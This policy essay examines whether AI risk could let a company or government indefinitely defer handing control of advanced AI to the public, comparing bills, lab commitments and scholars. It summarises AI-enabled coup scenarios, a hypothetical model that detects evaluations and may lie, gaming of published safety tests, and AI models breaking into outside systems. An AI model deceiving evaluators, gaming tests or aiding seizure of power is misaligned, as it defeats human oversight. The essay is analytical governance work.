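Unsurprisingly for a single sentence, the statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition has been met. Scientific consensus could mean a vote by an academy or a near-absence of dissent, and under the second reading a small group of sceptics could keep the ban in force for decades. Public buy-in is easier to measure, because a government could hold a referendum, but it is an unusual condition. None of the six governments made ending its emergency conditional on public consent, and neither House bill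 requires public approval to lift an order.

Unless someone built superintelligence in secret, no company or government would have it while a ban of this kind was in force, so the statement does not need to promise a handover. Whoever enforced the ban would still need powers of inspection, and the statement does not address how long those powers would last.

Earlier in 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a more limited halt, an immediate federal moratorium on AI data centres "until strong national safeguards are in place" (Office of Sen. Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Congress could meet this condition by passing a law, and everyone would know when it had done so. People could still argue about whether the safeguards were strong enough, and if Congress could not agree on any, the moratorium would continue by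 default.

### The terms compared

In the table, "handover" means a commitment to pass control of AI to someone else. The entries for California and the SAFE AI Act are based on their official summaries.

| Text or measure | Trigger or condition | Who judges | Time limit | Who can end it | Handover promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act (bill) | An incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | None | The Secretary, or a court if the company petitions within 60 days | None |
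| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then 90, renewable without limit | The Secretary or a court; it also lapses if nobody renews it | None |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | "Serious and immediate danger" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| California (recommendations) | An emergency | The state | Not stated | Not stated | None |
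| Sanders's speech | The general risks of AI | Nobody, as it has no legal force | None | Nobody needs to | None |
| Export controls, June 2026 | A way round one model's safeguards | Commerce Department | Lifted within the month | Commerce Department lifted them | None |
| OpenAI's charter | A suitable rival close to AGI | OpenAI | None | Not stated | Help for the rival, but no transfer to the public |
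| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Set dates and fundraising totals | Outsiders can count board seats | Four years for a majority | A large majority of shareholders can change it | Choice of most directors, to the trustees |
| Anthropic's training delay | Better security and alignment | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Anthropic | None |
| Anthropic's release pause | Better misuse filters | Anthropic | None | Anthropic | None |
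| Data centre moratorium (bill) | "Strong national safeguards" | Congress, in practice | None | Congress | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not stated | None | Not stated | None |

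## Could AI risk become a lasting reason to defer a handover?

None of the American bills or company commitments promises to pass control of advanced AI to the public, so no AI steward is late with such a handover. But a company or government may well make that promise as its systems grow more powerful. The argument that it could then put off the handover indefinitely has five premises:

1. The danger has no natural end, because each stronger model renews it.
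2. The steward holds most of the evidence about the danger and may keep it secret.
3. The steward can present a quiet period as proof that its controls work and should stay.
4. The steward's own development may create the danger it cites.
5. Nobody outside can force a review.

If all five are true, a steward that promised to hand over control "when it is safe" could keep it for as long as it liked without lying or breaking its promise.

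No single writer seems to have made the complete argument, but several have come close to parts of it. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for American officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has happened. Frazier's *Beware of panic policies*, published that January, had urged state legislators to resist the temptation to "move fast and ban things" when panic is highest. Frazier does take AI emergencies seriously. The law article *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) examined the clauses in 35 state constitutions that keep government running after a disaster, and argued that scholars should settle the scope and duration of legislatures' powers while things were calm.

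Frazier mainly worries about an emergency that starts too early, whereas the five premises describe one that ends too late. The two problems are connected because, if an emergency is declared over something that has not happened, there is no event whose end would also end the emergency.

In *Locked Down*, an essay on American AI policy, Leicht expects Washington's control over AI to "ratchet up, slowly but inevitably". Officials overreach after a scare, soften the restriction when people object, then leave the softer version in place. Leicht thinks most of them act reluctantly and for sensible reasons. Their control could still last, because a government that controls the chips and the best models can use them to watch competitors and stay ahead.

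Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, study how a small group might seize power, a more dramatic problem than a late handover. In one of their scenarios, a head of state cites national security to put all frontier AI under a new agency. He uses his exclusive access to win elections, stages a cyberattack that investigators blame on another country, and invokes emergency powers. They think a leader with loyal AI systems could stay in office indefinitely.

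### A danger without an end

A finding that this year's model is safe does not cover next year's, which may have untested abilities. If a thorough evaluation takes nine months and a stronger model arrives every six, there will always be a model that nobody has finished evaluating.

The danger from older models doesn't go away either. Leicht expects today's frontier risks to reappear in open-source models that people run on their own computers. Bostrom (2019) writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that a civilisation stays vulnerable to a technology until somebody invents an affordable protection or people lose the ability to make the dangerous thing. If neither happens, the world is "permanently vulnerable".

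Specific dangers seem less likely to become a lasting reason, as the quick end of the June 2026 export controls suggests. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), comparing AI to electricity and the internet and rejecting its treatment as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Electricity still kills people, but governments manage that danger with wiring codes and inspectors, without declaring an emergency that would later have to be ended.

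If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI risk would be a poor reason for a steward to keep special powers. The steward could still cite it, as Chiang Kai-shek kept citing the Communist rebellion long after the rebels had taken power in Beijing.

Whether the danger lasts therefore depends heavily on how it is worded. A danger described only as "AI risk" will probably never end, but the danger that a particular model can help an amateur make a pathogen might end within a year.

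### Evidence the steward can keep secret

Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of an AI project might be able to hide how capable their systems are. When they wrote in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. Outside auditors might also miss things because their AI tools were weaker than the company's.

Governments can keep the evidence secret too. According to Leicht, US officials already plan to keep secret which models count as frontier models. Once they do, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make policy, and nobody without a security clearance can check that claim.

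There can be a good reason for secrecy. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to stop publishing related work without explaining why, and explaining would have spread the knowledge. A steward with a truly dangerous system might face the same dilemma. But an honest steward and a dishonest one would both tell the public that they could not show the evidence.

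Bostrom also gives the opposing view, that a government becomes dangerously unaccountable when it uses secret information to justify drastic measures. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed that secrecy let the nuclear establishment "conduct business as usual".

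New laws have made AI developers somewhat less secretive since 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. California now requires large developers to publish how they assess and handle catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours. A European Union code of practice allows two days for incidents that seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure.

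Outsiders can learn from incident reports when something has gone wrong. The reports are much less useful for proving that a danger has passed, which outsiders would have to do if a steward did not want to leave.

### What a quiet period shows

The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) warns that an AI catastrophe "might not announce itself". If so, several years without an incident would not prove that AI was safe, but the steward could say those years proved its controls were working. An incident would also be a reason to keep the controls, so both outcomes would favour delay.

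People can learn little from a quiet period about whether a danger has gone. Suppose observers start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the danger is still real but contained, and a 50 percent chance that it has gone. If it has gone, two years will certainly pass without an incident. If it is real and the controls are good, the chance of two quiet years is, say, 95 percent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the danger is still real after *n* quiet two-year periods is 0.95ⁿ/(0.95ⁿ + 1), which is 49 percent after two years and 44 percent after ten.

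Observers would learn far more if the steward loosened its controls. Suppose a real danger had only an even chance of going two years without an incident under looser rules. The probability that the danger was real would fall to 33 percent after one two-year period without an incident and 11 percent after three. But if the danger is real, each trial also has an even chance of causing the incident that the controls were meant to prevent. Such trials have to be small, perhaps one model with a few hundred users, and easy to stop.

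Good test results can mislead in the same way. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that can recognise when its developers are evaluating it. It generally behaves like a helpful assistant, but the evaluators do not believe they could tell if it were lying. A steward in that position could truthfully say that nobody should trust the tests, even though the system had passed them all.

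### A steward that makes its own danger

Leicht observes that the worst AI risks of 2026 seemed to come from the organisations most concerned about safety, namely Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. They had access to the most dangerous models, and most others did not yet. A steward that keeps training stronger models may be like Myanmar's army, which helped create the danger it cited. Ukraine's government has a stronger case in this respect, because it cites missile attacks by another country.

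The steward's best defence is that rivals would build the same systems anyway. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer doubts its own safeguards but fears that holding back would let a less careful competitor take the lead. That fear can be reasonable. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about one of Anthropic's models, finds no credible reason to think that other leading laboratories will stay far behind for long.

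But this defence also works against the steward. If rivals soon have the same abilities, the steward no longer controls much, and delaying the handover protects nobody. To stay in control, the steward would have to hold them back. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leading project could do so by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them.

Outsiders could ask whether the danger would fall if the steward stopped building stronger systems. If it would, the steward can choose between continuing that work and handing over power early, and should not claim that events forced the delay.

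### Who could force a review

AI companies face pressures that Syria's rulers did not. Competitors can take their customers, courts can order them to produce documents, Congress can pass laws against them, and employees can resign and talk to the press. Leicht reports that OpenAI temporarily held back a series of models in 2026 because officials asked it to, although no law required this. So outsiders can force a review at American AI companies today.

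The claim that courts and legislatures act too slowly could become truer if AI progress speeds up. Davidson and colleagues point out that complex antitrust cases often take many years, as can new legislation, and that political action is generally easier to block than to start. A company could gain a very large lead while a court is still hearing a case about an earlier one.

Government stewards are harder to challenge, because classified evidence would make courts even more reluctant to question an emergency. Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos defend some uses of emergency power, but they stress on the law blog Notice & Comment that their proposed test is for stable democracies where courts actively review emergency measures and sunset clauses limit them. Even in a democracy, an agency guarding a secret AI system might not be subject to those checks.

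Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI removes the human limits that earlier expansions of presidential power still ran into. One of these limits, which Davidson and colleagues describe, is that soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders. In South Korea in 2024, hesitation among the security forces helped defeat martial law within hours. A president who had replaced such people with obedient AI systems would not face that hesitation.

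No government has yet replaced its army or civil service with AI, so courts, legislatures and reluctant officials can still force a review. Leicht wants Congress to pass a law on AI soon, while it has time to think, because laws written in a rush tend to give the executive more power. Leicht's example is the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks.

### The case for holding on

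The danger may be real, as the incidents of 2026 in which AI models broke into outside systems suggest.

Bostrom makes the best-known argument for strong and lasting control. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become much better at stopping dangerous individuals and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

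Some versions of the danger would require very intrusive controls. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with software monitoring the feeds for signs of mass murder. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

He also says governments might have to build such a system before they needed it, because making one reliable would take many years, while a new technology could become dangerous within days. States lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades and removed only part of it. Building the system carefully in calm times might even reduce the risk of tyranny, if the alternative was building a worse one in a panic.

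Bostrom acknowledges that a ready-made surveillance system would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these risks. His argument also supports only narrow powers, for stopping acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. It justifies keeping those powers for as long as the danger lasts, but not leaving them with the same people throughout, because successive elected governments could manage a permanent danger.

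Davidson and colleagues accept that centralising AI development could have benefits, including less racing between developers, more money for safety and better protection against theft. They still advise against it unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

A related proposal is that humanity should make itself safe before deciding what to do with its future. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in favour of the idea, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's claim in *The Precipice* (2020) that "we will have room to breathe" once we reach existential security, a state with a low risk of extinction or permanent collapse. Ord calls the next stage the long reflection. The online encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* places it between existential security and a final stage in which humanity fulfils its potential.

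The sequence looks a little like Sun Yat-sen's plan for China, in which military rule and tutelage came before constitutional government, but no party is in charge of the long reflection, and its supporters want it to prevent irreversible choices. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, the philosopher Will MacAskill links the long reflection to the aim that "we keep our options open". A steward that made itself impossible to remove would defeat that aim.

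Still, the plan has the same weakness as Sun's, because nobody has said who would decide when a stage was over. In a critical essay, *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson collects some of the proposed lengths for the reflection, which range from centuries to millions of years. He objects that if ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could veto the end, and the regime might continue forever. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) criticises the proposal more gently, arguing that people who plan for the very long term tend to underuse economics, political science and law. It suggests that these fields generally make bad futures look less likely, which would weaken the case for waiting.

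### Whether delay can always be corrected

The strongest argument for delay is that a premature handover may be irreversible. If the steward published a dangerous model, nobody could recall the copies, whereas a steward that waited too long could still hand over later.

This reasoning can justify any number of delays. Suppose waiting two more years lowers the probability of a catastrophe by *q*, the catastrophe would do harm *L*, and the delay does harm *c*. Waiting is worthwhile if *qL* exceeds *c*. If *L* is the end of civilisation, *qL* exceeds almost any *c*, even when *q* is one in a million, and the result will probably be the same at the next review.

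The argument rests on the doubtful assumption that delay is always reversible. A steward may become corrupt, or a worse group may replace it and use the system to make its own position permanent. If each two-year extension carried a 2 percent chance of that, the total risk after *n* extensions would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 18 percent after 20 years and 40 percent after 50. The 2 percent is invented, and the true figure could be far lower. But if handing over too early and delaying too long can both do permanent harm, the size of *L* alone can't determine whether to delay, and a steward has to compare two risks that it can only estimate badly.

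### Controlling a technology and governing people

Restricting a technology is also different from withholding self-government. Governments license explosives and guard plutonium without taking away anyone's vote. Mubarak's state of emergency let the police imprison people for years without trial, whereas a company that declines to release a model only leaves the public without a product. On this view, comparing an AI steward with Mubarak or Assad is unfair to the steward and trivializes what their prisoners suffered.

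This objection is right about most restrictions on AI today, but it gets weaker as governments and economies come to depend on AI. If one AI system advised every ministry, guided the police and ran much of industry, whoever controlled it would govern people even without holding office. Davidson and colleagues add that a government funded mostly by taxes on AI companies may have less reason to care whether its citizens prosper, as already happens in some countries rich in oil or minerals.

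The distinction between technology and self-government also suggests a way to hand over control without releasing the technology. A newly elected American president takes control of the nuclear arsenal on inauguration day, while the bomb designs stay secret. An AI steward could likewise pass its authority to an elected body while the system remained secured. The system's danger justifies securing it, but the steward would need a further argument for remaining in control.

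### A promise to hand over "when it is safe"

Suppose an international agency controls the world's most capable AI system. The agency has promised in its charter to hand control to an elected council "when it is safe", and its own experts review every two years whether that condition has been met.

At the first review the experts are satisfied with the system, but a stronger version is in training, so they extend the agency's control. A year later the system breaks into a hospital network during a test, and they extend it again. The next two years are quiet, and they take this as a sign that the tighter controls are working. At the fourth review they have an alarming result that they cannot publish without helping somebody reproduce it. Eight years have passed, and every expert has been honest. Nobody defined "safe", so the council cannot show that the agency has broken its promise.

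If Johnson is right that emergencies last mainly because of bad design, the agency's founders should have written a better promise, such as: "The agency will transfer control to the council on 1 January 2032, unless an independent panel finds, on published measures, that the transfer would cause a specified danger. A finding lasts two years." Each part of this promise would make the agency easier to hold to account but would also make a mistake more likely if the danger is real.

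**An outside judge.** The panel would need to examine the system directly. Wasil and colleagues recommend placing government auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Leicht prefers independent evaluators and thinks they could become more capable than government agencies. Either arrangement would give more people access to dangerous information, which would increase the risk of leaks and theft. To partly address leaks, Davidson and colleagues suggest that auditors question an AI system that can read the secret data but cannot reveal it. The panel would also know less than the people who built the system and might miss problems they would have caught. The agency would have to share its best tools with the panel, or the panel could be at a disadvantage from the start.

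**Published measures.** Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese framework with "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that mark an unacceptable risk. Setting such lines in advance makes it harder for developers to move them later. But a danger nobody foresaw in 2026 would not be on the list in 2032, and the panel might have to approve the transfer anyway. The agency could also train its system to do well on the published tests without making it any safer. The charter could address both problems by keeping the test questions secret and letting the panel, but not the agency, add new dangers if it gives written reasons. This would restore some of the discretion the measures were meant to remove.

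Insurance prices could provide another measure of AI risk. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers have a commercial reason to get the price right, but they would have very few past disasters to learn from and would rely on developers for much of their information.

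Under the rewritten promise, the agency loses control by default if the panel cannot agree. Invented figures can illustrate the harm. Suppose that a transfer would be dangerous in 20 of 100 reviews and safe in the other 80. In the dangerous cases, the panel blocks 15 transfers, wrongly approves two and cannot agree on three. In the safe cases, it approves 56, wrongly blocks 12 and cannot agree on 12. As in the story above, the agency's own experts always extend its control.

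| Who decides, and what happens without a decision | Safe handovers | Needless delays | Dangerous handovers | Dangers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's experts, who always extend | 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| The panel; the agency stays by default | 56 | 24 | 2 | 18 |
| The panel; the council takes over by default | 68 | 12 | 5 | 15 |

Replacing the experts with the panel brings 28 safe handovers for each dangerous one. Making handover the default brings only four more safe handovers for each additional dangerous one. If a dangerous handover means a catastrophe, nearly everyone would consider it more than four times as bad as two needless years of waiting, and many would say more than 28 times. On these figures, making handover the default is hard to defend, and some people would reject the panel too.

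The table makes the agency's experts look better than they should, because it counts each needless delay as lasting only two years. The panel will probably approve a safe transfer within the next two reviews, but experts who always extend will never approve it.

The founders could also make a mistaken handover less harmful. The council would take over the agency's authority on the appointed day, but the system would stay in the same building under the same guards, and releasing it would require a separate decision. A reckless council could still order the guards to stand down, so for the first few years the charter could require the panel's consent before anyone loosened the safeguards. The panel would then hold some of the power the agency had given up, and the charter would need to set an end date for that too.
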